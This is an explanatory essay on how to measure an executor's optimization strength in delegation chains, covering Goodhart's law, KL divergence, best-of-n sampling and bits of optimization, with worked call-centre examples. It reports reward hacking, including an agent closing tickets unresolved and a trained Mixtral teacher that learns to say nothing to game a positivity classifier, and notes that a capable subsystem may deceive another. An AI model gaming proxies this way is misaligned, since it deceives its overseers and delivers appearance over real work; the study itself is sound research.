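# How to represent an executor's optimization strength in simple models of delegation

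## The delegation chain and why it needs a variable for strength

Delegation is giving someone else a task along with some freedom over how to carry it out. Economists have long studied it in firms, where owners delegate to directors, directors to managers and managers to staff. Computer scientists now study it in groups of AI agents, where one language model takes a user's request and passes all or part of it to other models. A task may go through several hands before anyone acts on it, and its meaning can shift at each handover. Simple models of delegation represent this as a chain in which an objective enters at the top, each agent misreads it slightly, and an action comes out at the bottom. The common version of the model has a number for how faithfully each agent passes the objective on, but none for how hard each agent then optimizes what it understood, so it cannot be used to predict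 what happens as the agents become more capable.

Suppose the owner of a company tells its director to improve customer satisfaction. The owner means that customers should get what they paid for and have their problems fixed. The director takes satisfaction to mean whatever the quarterly survey measures, and asks a manager to raise the survey average. The manager asks the worker on the phones to get more top marks. None of these instructions is foolish. If the worker makes a modest effort, they will probably answer calls sooner, and customers will be better off. If the worker tries much harder to get top marks, they may find that the easiest way is to send the survey only to people who have just said thank you. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) describe a similar case in software in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, where an agent is told to resolve support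 tickets quickly and closes them unresolved.

### The chain in symbols

Write U for the true objective, meaning the score that the human principal (here the owner) would give to each possible option. The chain has k layers, numbered from the top. Layer 1 receives the objective from the principal and layer k acts on the world, so the director, manager and worker are layers 1, 2 and 3. Each layer is an executor: it receives an objective from above and optimizes that objective as it understands it. The score that layer i actually optimizes is its proxy objective, Vᵢ, and the difference between this and the objective it received is its interpretive error, ξᵢ (the Greek letter xi). If every layer hands its reading down as it stands, the errors simply add up:

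Vₖ = U + ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₖ

Each ξ is a function that assigns a value to every option. That value may be close to zero for almost everything a worker would normally do and very large for a few odd tactics. With only one layer, the formula reduces to the set-up in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's (2024) *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, where a measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy.

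The upper layers also make choices, but their options are instructions rather than the actions available to the bottom layer. A director picks one plan out of several, and a manager picks one target, which becomes the worker's objective.

*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes a two-layer chain of this kind for language models. The upper model may keep the task to itself, forward it unchanged, or forward an altered version, for instance by splitting it up, leaving out sensitive context or rephrasing its intent. The lower model sees only the forwarded text, not the original task or the upper model's reasoning, so it cannot check its reading against what the principal asked for.

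### The model with a constant loss per hop

The usual way to put numbers on a chain ignores the scores and counts how much of the intention survives. If each hop keeps the principal's intent with probability 1 − e, the share lost after k hops is

1 − (1 − e)^k

Darapaneni and colleagues work this out for chains of AI agents with e = 0.03. Five hops lose about 14 per cent of the original intent, and ten lose about 26 per cent.

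In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) trace the idea to a 1967 article on the economics of the firm by Oliver Williamson, who defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If a boss receives 90 per cent of the instructions intact and a worker receives 95 per cent of those, 85.5 per cent reach the worker. Williamson used this argument to explain why firms cannot grow without limit. His evidence was a set of experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a line. In one experiment, a drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat after eighteen people had each copied the previous copy.

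Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued instead in 1980 that cumulative error grows in a straight line with the length of the chain. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call this illogical, because a hop can only garble what has arrived intact. The difference is small for short chains. At 3 per cent per hop, ten hops lose 30 per cent on a straight line and 26 per cent by the formula. The objection also assumes that intent is a stock of intact pieces. If errors are added to a score, as in the chain above, a later error can enlarge or cancel an earlier one.

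Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, derives the same formula for the chance that a chain of agents fails under attack. The formula assumes that the agents err independently, that they all have the same error rate, and that no later agent repairs an earlier mistake. It gives an upper bound on the chance of failure if later agents can repair mistakes, or if errors tend to occur together, as they may when the models come from one family and share the same biases.

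Measurements fit the smooth curve only loosely. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on AI agents that carry out long tasks, and regard independent compounding as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law. Failures cluster at particular stages. In one test of running a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and seldom recovered. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports similarly uneven failures across 52 professional fields. Over long workflows, frontier models corrupted a quarter of document content on average, through sparse but severe errors. Both sources mainly study many steps of work, not many layers of management, so they apply to the chain only by analogy, but they give a reason to doubt that every hop loses the same 3 per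 cent.

More basically, the formula would ignore the executor's strength even if the curve fitted perfectly. If a weak executor at the bottom of a five-layer chain is replaced by a very capable one that misreads the objective to the same degree, the formula gives a loss of 14 per cent in both cases. Giving the capable executor a smaller e would assume that capability helps, which is the question the model is meant to answer. The formula also can't give a loss above 100 per cent, the point at which the principal gets none of what they wanted. It therefore can't represent a worker who withholds refunds until customers give a top mark, which leaves the owner with something worse than nothing.

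### Reading, searching and reach

Part of the difficulty is that "capability" covers several abilities with different effects on the chain. An executor may be good at reading the objective, which makes ξ small. It may be good at searching, meaning it finds the options its own reading ranks highest. It may also have a long reach, meaning a large set of available actions, however well it searches them. A new employee with the password to the refund system has more reach than an experienced one without it, but is no better at reading or searching.

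A more capable AI model will often improve on all of these abilities together, and the improvements can have opposing effects. Better reading shrinks the error, but harder searching with the same reading gives the remaining error more influence over the choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as optimization amplifying slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. Whether the principal gains on balance depends on which ability grew faster, which a model with a single variable for capability cannot represent.

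Reach differs from the other two because the layer above can often set it directly. Darapaneni and colleagues split an agent's authority into what data it may see, what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take. They recommend that authority never widen from one hop to the next. Such a rule limits the damage a misreading can do but doesn't change the executor's skill at searching.

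The variable also needs a separate value for each layer. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish designs that keep working as the whole system becomes stronger from designs that keep working when one part becomes much stronger than another. They call the second property robustness to relative scale. In their example, one part of an agent forms beliefs and another acts on them. If the acting part becomes too capable, it may do better by deceiving the part that forms beliefs. A chain with a brilliant worker under a mediocre manager could have the same kind of problem, and a single strength value for the whole chain would not show the difference between them.

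### Two meanings of "amplifying error"

Optimization strength is how far an executor's choice moves towards options it scores highly, compared with the choice it would have made without optimizing. The claim that strength "amplifies error" can mean two things, and invented scores for the worker on the phones show the difference. The true score is the owner's, the proxy score is the worker's, and the shortfall is the proxy score minus the true score.

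| What the worker does | Proxy score | True score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers calls sooner | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rings back everyone who complained | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Surveys only customers who said thank you | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Holds back refunds until the customer gives a top mark | 9 | −2 | 11 |

The worker always has the same five options and the same misreading. A worker who considers only the first two will answer calls sooner, and one who considers three will ring people back. Up to that point, the shortfall grows, but the owner still gains from each increase in effort. A worker who considers all five chooses the last, and the owner ends up worse off than if the worker had carried on as before. This is a reversal, in which more optimization strength lowers the true score.

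In the chain, the shortfall of the final choice is the sum of all the layers' errors at that option. The executor's strength affects this shortfall only by changing which option the executor chooses.

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, includes cases of both kinds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang represent optimization as keeping only the top share of options, ranked by the measure. They distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimization doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. In one of their examples, the true score is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. As the optimizer becomes more selective, the true score of the options it keeps rises at first and then stays flat, while the shortfall keeps growing.

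Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form, in which the measure becomes less and less informative about the goal but the goal keeps rising to its maximum. This happens when the goal and the measure's error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. If the error is independent of the goal and has a quarter of its variance, their formula implies that options scoring above some high threshold m on the measure average about 0.8m on the goal, a shortfall of about 0.2m. Both the goal and the shortfall grow without limit as m rises.

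In their strong case, extreme errors are fairly common and occur mostly on options with little true value, and the true score instead falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. For one setting of their formula, doubling the threshold cuts the expected true score to a quarter. Their weak category requires only that the true score stay below its maximum, so it includes cases where the score stays flat as well as cases where it falls partway.

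An answer about shortfall can therefore be wrong about reversal. Imagine that extra strength in the manager raises the proxy score of the final choice by 6 and its true score by 2, while the same extra strength in the worker raises the proxy score by 1 and lowers the true score by 1. The shortfall grows by 4 in the manager's case and by 2 in the worker's, so on that measure the manager amplifies error more. Only the worker's extra strength hurts the owner. (The figures are arbitrary and could as easily run the other way.)

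The remedies also differ. Demski and Garrabrant compare the ordinary shortfall to drafting basketball players by height. The tallest candidates will, on average, play less well than their height suggested. A selector who expects this can avoid disappointment, but may well pick the same players. Reversals tend to occur when strong optimization leads to unfamiliar choices for which the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds, and tests with weak optimizers may not reveal this problem.

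### What a strength variable should do

The missing variable could be divergence from a base policy, the number of samples in best-of-n sampling, bits of optimization or search breadth, and some requirements apply whichever is used.

The variable should equal zero when nobody is optimizing, which requires describing what the executor would have done anyway, its base policy. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay that reviews several proposed definitions, starts from such a default distribution. One commenter replied that finding the right default is practically the entire problem. The same result can be trivial or impressive depending on what one assumes would have happened without any effort. Getting a taco, for example, is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Researchers usually have to guess a person's default, but they can at least observe a language model's by sampling from a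 chosen starting version.

Strength should also depend on the executor's own ranking of the options, not the principal's. A worker who pursues top marks relentlessly is a strong optimizer of the wrong thing, and a variable that gave credit only for true satisfaction would again mix searching with reading. Strength also shouldn't depend on the units, since nobody in the chain works harder when the company scores its survey from 0 to 100 instead of 1 to 5. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats any definition that changes under such rescaling as very questionable. The essay tries to repair one such definition by measuring every outcome against the worst possible one, but this fails because adding a terrible outcome that never occurs can make the measured optimization arbitrarily low.

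The variable must be measurable on a real system, or the chain remains a thought experiment. A definition that requires ranking every possible state of the world is not measurable in practice unless a sample of states can replace the full list.

A usable strength variable needs a known rule for combining the values of separate layers, including when they can be added. A manager and a worker optimize slightly different objectives over different kinds of options. If the manager has strength 2 and the worker has strength 3, assigning the chain a strength of 5 would treat their efforts as pushing in the same direction.

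Finally, the variable must allow comparison between methods of strengthening an executor. One developer may train it further, and another may have it write a hundred answers and keep the best. To represent both methods in the same chain, a modeller needs a scale on which equal values mean equal pressure on the proxy and, ideally, similar effects on the true score.

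## Divergence from a base policy

An executor's base policy gives each option a probability, and optimization shifts probability towards the options the executor scores highly. The size of this shift can serve as the strength variable. Researchers usually measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. AI developers already track this divergence during training to keep a language model close to its starting version.

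### A worked example with three options

Write Q(x) for the probability of option x under the base policy and P(x) for its probability once the executor optimizes. The divergence of P from Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all the options. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

Take the worker on the phones again, with three of the earlier options and invented probabilities. Left alone, the worker answers calls sooner on 70 per cent of days, rings back everyone who complained on 29 per cent, and surveys only customers who said thank you on 1 per cent. When the worker tries for top marks, the figures become 20.7, 63.2 and 16.1 per cent. The terms of the sum are

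0.207 × ln(0.207 / 0.70) ≈ −0.25

0.632 × ln(0.632 / 0.29) ≈ 0.49

0.161 × ln(0.161 / 0.01) ≈ 0.45

and they add up to 0.69 nats, or about 1 bit. Single terms can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The divergence in the other direction, KL(Q‖P), is 0.60, so KL isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, interpret KL as a measure of evidence. An observer watches the worker's choices and wants to know whether they come from the optimized policy or the base policy. If they come from the optimized policy, KL is the average amount of evidence for this that the observer gets. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so the observer learns fairly little about this worker from a single day.

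### An agent that trades score against divergence

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) build a whole theory of decision-making around this measure. Their agent has a score V for every option but limited resources for finding the best one. It chooses P to maximize

expected score − (1/β) × KL(P‖Q)

where β (beta) sets how cheaply the agent can move away from its base policy. They justify the KL term by treating deliberation as a search, in which the agent draws options at random until it lands in a target set. The cost of the search is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws.

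The policy that maximizes this expression is

P*(x) = Q(x) exp(βV(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of Q(x) exp(βV(x)) over all the options, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no other policy does better, substitute P* into the agent's objective. For any policy P, the objective equals (log Z − KL(P‖P*)) / β. Since a divergence can't be negative, the largest possible value is (log Z) / β, and the agent reaches it only by choosing P*.

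For the worker, using the proxy and true scores from the earlier example, the rule gives these results:

| β | Answers sooner | Rings back | Surveys only the thankful | KL in nats | Expected proxy score | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0 | 3.62 | 2.27 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.15 | 4.20 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 0.69 | 4.91 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 2% | 34% | 64% | 2.68 | 6.26 | 1.06 |
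| Infinite | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.61 | 7.00 | 0 |

At β = 0, the worker follows the base policy. As β grows without limit, the worker settles on the option with the highest proxy score, like a perfectly rational agent. Between these extremes, the worker is more likely to choose higher-scoring options but may still choose others. The last column shows a reversal. Ortega and colleagues also allow negative values of β, which make low-scoring options more likely and can represent an opponent.

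### Budgets and values of β

A modeller can give the agent a KL budget instead of setting β. The budget limits how far the agent may move from its base policy, and the agent maximizes its score within that limit. Gottwald and Braun (2018) show in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* that the two descriptions are equivalent. The budget constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, and β is the value at which the agent uses exactly its full budget. In the table, a worker with a budget of 0.69 nats behaves like one with β = 1. Raising the budget above 4.61 nats changes nothing, because the worker has by then put all the probability on the top-scoring option.

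KL divergence is a better strength variable than β, because rescaling the survey changes a worker's β but not the divergence.

The meaning of β varies between papers. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) follows the common practice in language-model training of multiplying the KL term by β instead of dividing by it, so a large β means weak optimization.

For language models, a developer can estimate the link between β and KL before any training. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, sample answers from the base model, score them and weight each by exp(βV). The weighted average score estimates what the best policy would achieve at that β, and the same weights give an estimate of its KL. They prove that both estimates converge on the true values as the number of samples grows. But at high β, a few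 rare, high-scoring answers receive most of the weight. In the worker's case, a sample of fifty days would miss the 1 per cent option more often than not, and the estimate would level off at the score for ringing people back.

### How much score a KL budget can buy

If the executor's proxy score under the base policy is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a budget of K nats can raise the expected score by at most σ√(2K). *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof for an agent choosing among responses with independent Gaussian scores, and the same steps apply to any single executor.

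Write E_P for an average under policy P and E_Q for an average under the base policy. The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any function f of the options for which the averages exist:

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)]

This is the earlier result about the bounded-rational agent in another form, with f in place of βV. Now set f = t(V − μ), where t is any positive number. For a Gaussian score, E_Q[exp(t(V − μ))] equals exp(t²σ²/2), so the inequality becomes

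t × (gain in expected score) ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, so the best bound comes from the t that minimizes the right-hand side. Increasing t shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. Their sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where each term equals σ√(K/2), so the best bound is σ√(2K).

An agent that follows the choice rule above reaches this limit. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(βV), called exponential tilting, raises its mean by βσ² and leaves its width unchanged. The divergence between two bell curves of equal width is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so here it is β²σ²/2. Setting this equal to K gives β = √(2K)/σ and a gain of exactly σ√(2K).

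The returns diminish, since half a nat raises the expected score by one standard deviation, 2 nats by two and 8 nats by four. If the survey averages from a manager's usual plans have a standard deviation of 5 points, a budget of 2 nats can raise the expected average by at most 10 points.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to every score whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, with a suitable value of σ. The bound applies to any method, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. For somewhat heavier tails, the bound gains an extra term proportional to K.

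Under the base policy, the worker's scores have a standard deviation of 0.97. Using this as σ in the formula at 0.69 nats gives a limit of 1.14 on the gain. The actual gain is 1.29, which exceeds that limit because the scores aren't Gaussian; one rare option scores much higher than the rest. For a score with a fixed range, half the range is always a safe value for σ. Here that is 2, which gives a looser limit of 2.35.

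Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the bound with an exact formula that holds for any distribution of scores. The best policy at a given β gains 1/β times the sum of the divergences in both directions. For the worker at β = 1, this gives the correct gain of 0.69 + 0.60 = 1.29. The formula agrees with the square-root rule when scores are Gaussian, although they present it as a correction to that rule. In the Gaussian case both divergences equal K, so the gain is 2K/β, which equals σ√(2K).

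The bound also applies to losses, and to scores that the executor isn't pursuing. If the true score has thin tails under the base policy, with spread σ, an executor within K nats of that policy can't lower the expected true score by more than σ√(2K), however badly it misreads the objective. But if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, an executor can reach a very high proxy score on a tiny KL budget with no real gain in the true score.

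### Adding up the layers

KL has a property that suits it to chains. Suppose a manager picks an instruction x₁ and a worker then picks an action x₂. The divergence of the pair is

KL(manager's choice) + average over x₁ of KL(worker's choice, given x₁)

where the average uses the instructions that the optimizing manager actually sends. Mathematicians call this the chain rule. For k layers, the divergence of the whole chain is the sum of k such terms, one for each layer.

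Say the manager would normally ask for higher survey marks half the time and for fewer repeat calls the other half. After optimizing, the manager asks for survey marks 90 per cent of the time, a shift of 0.37 nats. The worker moves 0.69 nats from the base policy when told to raise marks, and 0.10 nats when told to reduce repeat calls. The divergence of the chain is

0.37 + 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.10 ≈ 1.00 nat

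The worker's base policy here is what the worker would do with a given instruction without trying hard. If the manager sends an unusual instruction and the worker carries it out in the ordinary way, all of the divergence is attributed to the manager, even if the worker would never otherwise have taken the resulting action.

The sum measures how far the chain has moved, whether or not the layers moved in the same direction. If the manager's divergence is 2 nats and the worker's is 3, the sum is 5 nats. For a thin-tailed score of the final action, the bound then limits the change to σ√10, or about 3.2σ. Adding separate limits for each layer would give about 4.4σ, so modellers should add the divergences before taking the square root. An observer who sees only the final actions will measure at most 5 nats, and often less, because differently worded instructions can lead to the same action.

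Gottwald and Braun use this additivity to extend the bounded-rational agent to systems of many agents. A sequence of N decision steps maximizes

expected score − Σ (1/βₖ) × (average KL at step k)

where each step k has its own βₖ, and they later allow each agent within a step to have its own value as well. One of their examples is a call centre with 24 kinds of call. An agent who starts with no preference among 24 possible answers needs log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, to give every caller the best one. They divide the work among ten agents with smaller budgets, and use the model to compare different ways of arranging them.

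In the optimal system, each agent judges its options by the expected score from the agents after it, minus their information costs. Suppose the worker from the table has β = 1. Telling this worker to raise marks leads to an expected proxy score of 4.91 at an information cost of 0.69, so the instruction is worth 4.22 to the manager. This net value is called the free energy of the worker's decision.

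All of Gottwald and Braun's agents pursue the same score, so none of them misinterprets the objective. To include interpretive error, a model of delegation must give each layer i its own proxy objective Vᵢ and have it weigh its instructions by the value of Vᵢ that it expects the chain to deliver. The layers then no longer solve a single joint problem, and the result depends on how well each layer predicts the layers below it.

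The other change is that Gottwald and Braun let the system optimize the base policy too. Each agent's best base policy is then its own average behaviour, so a worker who games the survey in every situation has a divergence of zero. To measure optimization strength, the modeller has to fix the base policy in advance.

### Where the measure misleads

KL counts every change in behaviour, including those unrelated to the objective. If the worker says "hello" on half of all calls and "good morning" on the rest, then switches to "good morning" every time, the switch adds 0.69 nats of KL per call without changing any score. That is about as much KL as the whole move to β = 1 in the table. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, raise this problem for language models, where training may alter a model's style without raising its proxy score or its true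 score. They conclude that KL is a good gauge of optimization within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods, because the relationship between KL and optimization is very different for reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. An executor's measured KL is best read as an upper limit on how much useful optimization it has done.

A small divergence can also have large effects. If a course of action has probability p under the base policy, an executor can make it certain with a divergence of log(1/p). A divergence of 10 nats is therefore enough to guarantee something that the base policy does once in about 22,000 attempts.

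Cohen and colleagues observed the effect in an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base policy. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier that rated the replies gave each empty one a neutral score, half the maximum. The first few silences used much of the budget. After that, silence was the natural continuation of the conversation and used almost none. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better than the trained agent's 89 per cent of the time.

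Averaging divergence per word or per step hides this kind of change. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent's divergence per token (roughly a word) was lower, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence. In a delegation chain, this means adding up an executor's divergence over the whole task.

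KL is infinite if the executor ever takes an action that has zero probability under the base policy. This is useful for safety, because any finite budget rules out such actions, but it makes strength harder to measure. If the company lets the worker issue refunds for the first time, a policy that issues any has infinite divergence from the old base policy, even if the worker has only gained an option and isn't optimizing harder. The modeller has to measure strength from a new base policy that includes refunds. Divergence is also infinite when the base policy always makes the same choice and the executor ever makes a different one.

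Comparing two agents is harder still when their base policies differ. Suppose two workers both end up surveying only thankful customers, but one used to do so 1 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. They have diverged from their base policies by 4.6 and 1.2 nats respectively. The first has optimized more by this measure, although the owner has the same problem with both. A language model's starting version may also contain a good deal of optimization from earlier training, which is left out when divergence is measured from that version.

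Measuring everyone against a shared reference does not solve the problem either. Cohen and colleagues prove that two policies can each be arbitrarily close to the same base policy and still be infinitely far from each other. For example, a trusted employee might never withhold refunds, while a model trained to imitate that employee withholds them once in a thousand cases. The employee's divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats. An executor that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the employee. Staying close to an imitation of a trustworthy person therefore does not guarantee staying close to that person.

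### Other divergences

KL is one of many measures that compare P(x) with Q(x) option by option. Gottwald and Braun (2019) show in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* that as β rises, the agent described above moves further from its base policy on every such measure in a broad class. For a single agent of this kind, the choice of divergence doesn't affect which of two settings of β counts as stronger, but it does affect how much stronger. It can also change the order of agents that have different scores or base policies.

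The chi-squared divergence puts much more weight on rare options. Its value is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1

For the worker at β = 1 this is about 3.0, and most of it comes from the option that started at 1 per cent. A worker who always chooses that option has a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL of 4.6. If the option had started at one in a million, chi-squared would be about a million, while KL would only rise to 13.8.

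Huang and colleagues use a chi-squared penalty to address a weakness of KL penalties in training. Developers often estimate a proxy score from human ratings of the base policy's answers, so answers that the base policy rarely gives have few ratings and unreliable scores. Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too weak to keep a model away from such answers. The sum in the chi-squared formula, which they call a coverage coefficient, indicates how much data a developer needs before trusting the scores of a given policy. They prove that with a chi-squared penalty, the data only need to cover the policy the developer hopes to match. Methods that don't guard against unreliable scores need data that cover every policy the training might produce.

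Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, has the opposite fault because it treats a move of 5 percentage points as equally large whether the option began at 50 per cent or at zero. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation, only the actions with the highest proxy score become more likely. If the principal fears those actions, the limit gives poor protection even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. Total variation also can't exceed 1, so it can differ only slightly between a strong optimizer and a very strong one.

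Gottwald and Braun prove that, within this family, only KL and its multiples add up exactly across steps. For the others, the divergence of a whole decision is at least the sum of the divergences of its parts, and it can be more. For example, two independent choices that each have a chi-squared divergence of 1 have a joint divergence of 3. One executor making both choices would have a strength of 3, but two executors making one choice each would have strengths that add up to 2 for the same choices. A modeller can still use both measures, with KL as the strength variable and a cautious principal limiting the chi-squared divergence of an executor whose proxy score rests on little data.

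## Sample counts and bits of optimization

An executor can also optimize harder by making more attempts. In best-of-n sampling, it draws n candidates from its base policy, scores each with its proxy objective and keeps the highest-scoring one. When n is 1, the executor follows its base policy. A worker who drafts sixteen replies to a customer and sends the one most likely to earn a top mark is using best-of-16. AI developers use this method with language models because it needs no extra training. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes it as well suited to studying what happens when a proxy becomes a target, because it performs reliably and is easy to analyse.

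A modeller can set the sample count n exactly. Rescaling the survey changes nothing, because n acts only through the executor's ranking. But an executor that draws 100 samples is not a hundred times as strong as one that draws a single sample, and a sample count can't describe an executor that became stronger through training. Converting n into KL divergence solves both problems.

### The divergence of best-of-n

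Suppose the scores are continuous, so that no two candidates ever tie. Give each candidate a rank u, the share of the base policy's output that scores lower. A single draw from the base policy is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has density nuⁿ⁻¹, while the base policy's density is 1 everywhere. With no ties, the rank identifies the candidate, so the divergence between the two policies is

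KL = average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n − 1) × average of ln u

where both averages use the winner's rank. The average of ln u is the integral of nuⁿ⁻¹ ln u from 0 to 1, which equals −1/n. This gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The result is 0.19 nats for two samples, 1.40 for ten, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000. Once n is large, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 nats.

Mroueh derives the same formula in a different way and extends it to other divergences. The chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. Going from 100 to 1,000 samples adds 2.3 nats of KL but multiplies this bound by about ten. KL can therefore understate the risk of extra samples for a principal who worries about rare options with unreliable scores.

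### When the formula is too high

Many papers on language models have treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that in general it is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n gives the good answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula keeps rising with n, even though further samples cannot improve the result once the executor has found its favourite option.

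For a finite list of options with different scores, they give the exact probabilities. Best-of-n chooses option x with probability

F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ

where F(x) is the chance that one base draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Applied to the worker on the phones, with the same invented scores and base policy as before, this gives:

| n | Answers sooner | Rings back | Surveys only the thankful | KL by the formula | Actual KL | Expected true score |
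|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 24% | 72% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.45 | 2.64 |
| 16 | 0.3% | 85% | 15% | 1.84 | 1.29 | 2.55 |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 63% | 3.62 | 2.72 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.91 | 4.60 | 0.00 |

The error is small when the executor is unlikely to draw the same candidate twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no candidate has a base probability above δ. With 100 samples and no candidate more likely than one in a million, the error is at most about 0.02 nats. The error grows to at least about ln(nε) − 1 when n is many times 1/ε, where ε is the base probability of the top-scoring candidate. For the worker at n = 1,000, this bound is 1.3 nats, which matches the table.

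The formula works well for long answers from a language model because each answer is so improbable. For short factual questions such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it clearly too high once n reached about 20. They suggest using the winning answer's base probability, ε, to estimate the divergence. A simple estimate is ln((1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε), and they give a refined version that corrects its tendency to overshoot when answers are rare.

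The true divergence can also rise in steps. In one constructed case, a model has five possible outputs, and the best has a probability of one in 10,000. The divergence levels off after a few samples and rises again only when n approaches 10,000. A developer who tested such an executor with 10, 100 and 1,000 samples could easily conclude that it had stopped changing.

### What the samples buy

If scores are Gaussian, choosing the best of n samples raises the expected score by the standard deviation of the base policy's scores times the average maximum of n standard normal draws. The gain is 1.54 standard deviations for ten samples, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If a manager's usual plans produce survey averages with a standard deviation of 5 points, choosing the best of ten plans adds 7.7 points on average, and the best of 1,000 adds 16.2.

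*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that when the true score is Gaussian, no method of choosing among n samples can do better on average than the expected maximum, since it can't choose anything better than the best sample. The paper also gives a simple upper limit of √(2 ln n) on the expected maximum, which approaches this limit as n grows. The limit is loose at ordinary sample sizes. For ten samples it is 2.15, while the actual gain is 1.54.

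### Bits of optimization

Sample counts and KL both describe how an executor chooses. A proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, instead looks at the outcome. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts the outcomes that the executor ranks at least as high as the one it reached, divides by the number of all possible outcomes and takes the negative logarithm:

bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

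An executor that reaches its second-favourite outcome out of eight has landed in the top quarter of the possibilities, which is 2 bits of optimization. A one-in-a-million outcome counts as 19.9 bits. The definition uses only a ranking, so the units of the score don't matter. When outcomes are too numerous to count or not equally likely, a probability replaces the share of outcomes. The number of bits then measures how surprising such a good result would be if nobody were optimizing.

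The number of bits depends heavily on how the outcomes are weighted. Suppose the worker with three options surveys only thankful customers. Counting the options equally gives that outcome a share of one in three, or 1.6 bits, while weighting them by the base policy gives one in a hundred, or 6.6 bits. Listing ten ways of answering calls sooner as separate options would raise the equal-count figure to 3.6 bits, even though the worker's behavior would be the same.

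Commenters on the essay raised a related problem with search spaces that have no natural limit. A search for the shortest program that reproduces the human genome could cover all programs under one gigabyte or all programs under ten gigabytes. The larger space makes the task barely harder but adds an enormous number of bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* avoids counting by measuring the share as a probability under a default distribution, so 2 bits always means a default probability of one in four.

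One reader of that essay objected to using surprise because someone who understood an executor completely would never be surprised by it, and so would find no optimization. The reply was that the surprise is hypothetical. It is the surprise of someone who assumes no optimizer is present, and learning more about the real optimizer doesn't change what would have happened without it. In a delegation chain, the base policy can serve as the no-optimizer baseline, so the bits and the KL divergence are both measured relative to it.

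### What the bits leave out

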